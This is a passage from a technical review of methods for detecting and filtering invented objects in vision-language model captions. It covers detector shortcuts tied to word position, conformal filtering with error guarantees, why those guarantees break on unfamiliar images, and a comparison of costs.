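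To test whether the detectors were using position, the researchers deleted all sentences before an object and recomputed its score. They then replaced those sentences with neutral filler, which removed their content but kept the object late in the text. By this comparison, position accounted for 98% of the change in PAS and 93% of the change in SVAR on LLaVA-1.5-13B. It accounted for 67% and 20% of the change in two detectors that compare the word's internal representation with those of image patches.

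Chen and colleagues also kept the captions but replaced every photograph with a plain grey image. A detector that depends on the photograph should then fail. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, PAS and SVAR hardly changed, although a few other VLMs gave different results.

When the researchers asked for the smallest or least obvious objects first, invented objects appeared earlier in the captions, and PAS and SVAR fell to nearly chance on LLaVA-1.5-13B. The effect varied between VLMs. An object's position in the caption still worked as a shortcut on a second collection of ordinary photographs and with other ordinary prompts, so a good score on a new dataset is weak evidence that a detector uses the image.

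Trained detectors can learn shortcuts too. In *HaloProbe* (2026), a conventionally trained detector was right only 52.7% of the time on groups of examples where the usual shortcuts fail. *VIB-Probe* (2026) reports that an existing probe, trained on POPE's yes/no questions, lost 32.4% of its performance when tested on written descriptions.

VGD appears to use more than a word's position in the caption. Its AUROC was still 0.88 when Yang and colleagues compared objects of the same kind at similar positions. CLOSE's question leaves out the caption, so a word's position can't directly affect the answer. Neither system has been given the test that asks for small objects first.

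CLOSE's question can still fail as Vo and colleagues' yes-or-no questions did, when the expectation behind an invented fact also produces the "yes".

### Conformal filtering: a threshold with a guarantee

VGD and CLOSE don't promise any particular error rate. Conformal filtering does, under one strong condition. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, applied it to VLMs in a system called ConfLVLM. Like other claim checkers, it scores each claim in a caption and keeps only those above a threshold. Labelled captions determine the threshold:

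1. For each of n labelled captions, find the highest score among its false claims. A threshold at that score would remove every false claim in the caption.
2. Sort these n values from lowest to highest.
3. Use the value at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of captions that may still contain an error.

Suppose α is 20% and the highest-scoring false claims in nine labelled captions score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.60. A new caption claims a dog (0.92), a bench (0.74), a frisbee (0.55) and a bicycle (0.30). The filter keeps only the dog and the bench. If the frisbee was real, the filter has removed a true claim.

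The guarantee comes from a counting argument. The new caption's false claims also have a highest score, though nobody knows what it is. If the caption comes from the same source as the other nine, that score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. In eight of those places, it is no higher than 0.60, so the filter removes every false claim. The guarantee holds even if the scoring method is poor, but the filter then removes more true claims.

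Li and colleagues used 400 labelled COCO captions to set the threshold and 100 to test it, with claims labelled by GPT-4o. The share of LLaVA-1.5 captions with at least one error fell from 87.8% to 10.0%, as intended. (The abstract describes these as error rates for claims, but the main text applies the 87.8% to whole responses.)

The published scores imply that about a third of LLaVA-1.5's claims were false, and that the filter removed roughly nine in ten of the true ones. Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026), in *IntroConformal*, report that the filter left 57% of the captions empty. An empty caption counts as free of errors, so of every 100 captions, the ten or so with errors were among the 43 that still had text. Almost a quarter of the captions with text therefore contained an error.

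A better score leaves fewer captions empty. ConfLVLM uses CLIP to compare each claim with the image, while IntroConformal asks the VLM whether the claim is true and uses the probability of "yes" as the score, much as CLOSE does. For LLaVA-1.5, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.82 and the share of empty captions fell from 57% to 25%. About 12% of the remaining captions contained an error. By the same calculation as before, the filter still removed roughly two-thirds of the true claims.

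IntroConformal also has a different guarantee, which limits the average share of false claims among those it keeps. The nominal limit is 10%, but correcting for trying many thresholds raises it to 17%. With 400 labelled captions, the method needs a safety margin of about five percentage points, so it accepts a threshold only if the measured error is below 4.6%. More labelled captions would shrink the margin.

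As models improve, more of the claims that filtering removes are true. On Qwen3-VL-8B, IntroConformal left no caption empty, but 88% of the claims it removed were true. Labelling mistakes also make the filter remove more claims. Randomly flipping 5% of LLaVA-1.5's calibration labels raised the share of empty captions from 25% to 54%, although the error rate stayed below the limit.

Another way to keep true claims is to gather more evidence before rejecting them. In *Look Again Before You Abstain*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had the VLM re-examine doubtful claims in five enlarged crops of the image and took the highest score. This can also raise the scores of false claims, so keeping the old threshold broke the guarantee on the error rate in almost every trial. Setting the threshold on the new scores restored the guarantee. On written captions in which 20.6% of claims were false, the system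 could keep 34% of claims with a guaranteed error rate below 10%, compared with 24% without the second look.

Xu and colleagues also found a test for left-right claims that is in effect a small logical rule, applied to the image instead of the text. If "the cup is left of the plate" is true, it becomes false when the image is flipped horizontally, so the claim's estimated probability should fall. Using this test raised the AUROC for such claims from 0.57 to 0.77.

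### Why the guarantee fails on unfamiliar images

The counting argument works only if the new caption is exchangeable with the labelled ones, which means that shuffling all ten would not change the probabilities. Captions of OOD images are not exchangeable with captions of ordinary ones. If half the captions of OOD images contain a false claim that scores above 0.60, half will still contain an error after filtering, although the filter was set to allow errors in 20% of captions.

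A conformal image classifier gives a list of possible labels that should include the right one for a chosen share of images, such as 90%, but it can fall short when the images are degraded. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tested three CLIP-type models on images with noise, blur and compression. From the mildest damage to the worst, the share of lists with the right label fell from 90.5% to 86.6% for CLIP and from 88.5% to 70.0% for SigLIP.

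Image damage can also make a system return no labels. In *Predicted Class Correction* (2026), which used thresholds set on clean images, the strongest loss of contrast left 76% of the label lists empty, and only 5% included the right label. An empty list would be the safer failure for a caption filter, but nobody can know in advance which kind of failure a new shift will cause.

The same problem affects filters for text. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) used arithmetic problems to set a threshold with a target error rate of 5%, but the error rate was 14.8% on a different set of maths problems. Li et al. and Atabuzzaman et al. took their calibration and test images from the same collections, so their results don't show what happens to VLM captions when the test images come from a different collection.

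If the shift is a covariate shift, reweighting the labelled examples can correct for it:

weight = how common such images are in use ÷ how common they are in the labelled set

Suppose 10 of 100 labelled photographs were taken at night, but half of the new ones will be. Each night photograph gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5, and each daytime one gets 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56. The ten night photographs now carry half the total weight, so the set is only about as informative as 36 equally weighted photographs, which makes the threshold less certain.

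In *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026), a study of models that predict robot movements, coverage guaranteed at 90% fell to 55% under the strongest shift. Learned weights recovered almost all of the loss but made the predictions less precise. In practice the weights are estimates. In *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, Lou and Luo (2026) prove limits on how much errors in the weights can raise the true error rate.

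Reweighting can't help with images that have no counterpart in the labelled set. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) states this limit, which applies to many of the images that matter most here. If none of the labelled photographs was taken at night, for example, there are no night images to give more weight to. The remedy is to label new examples, and in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), 1,000 labelled images from the new source restored the guarantee. A hospital can do this for a new scanner, but it isn't possible for an obstacle that appears on the road only once.

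### Comparing the costs

VGD and CLOSE both report AMBER results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table also includes OWL, which adjusts the model's attention throughout the caption without checking individual objects. The last column shows the change in COCO caption length.

| Method | Invented share of object mentions | Labelled objects mentioned | Caption length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 7.8% | 51.0% | – |
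| OWL | 4.4% | 34.9% | −31% |
| VGD, set to keep 90% of real mentions | 4.4% | 50.8% | +1% |
| VGD, set to keep 70% | 2.8% | 38.2% | +3% |
| CLOSE, refusing 20% | 2.2% | 50.3% | −4% |
| CLOSE, refusing 40% | 0.9% | 41.8% | −13% |
| CLOSE, refusing 50% | 0.5% | 35.5% | −19% |

The first four rows come from Yang and colleagues and the last three from Wang and Lai, whose unchecked model scored almost the same (7.7% and 51.7%). OWL and the milder VGD setting leave the same share of invented objects, but OWL's captions are much shorter and mention far fewer real objects. Caption length is not always a reliable guide to coverage, since the stricter VGD setting made captions slightly longer while coverage of the labelled objects fell by a quarter.

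These checkers add a modest amount of computation. VGD took 1.61 times as long as ordinary generation on short NoCaps captions. CLOSE took 1.07 to 1.20 times as long on COCO and up to 1.50 times as long on AMBER. PAS adds almost no computation because it uses attention that the model already computes. IntroConformal needs one more run of the VLM for each claim, and Xu and colleagues' second look needs up to five.

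Access may be the bigger obstacle, because PAS, VGD and CLOSE use a model's internal activity, so outside users can't add them to most commercial VLMs. ConfLVLM and many of the logic-based checkers can work from just the image and the finished text. VGD and CLOSE also check only whether objects exist, so they wouldn't flag a caption that gave the wrong colour for a dress that is in the image.
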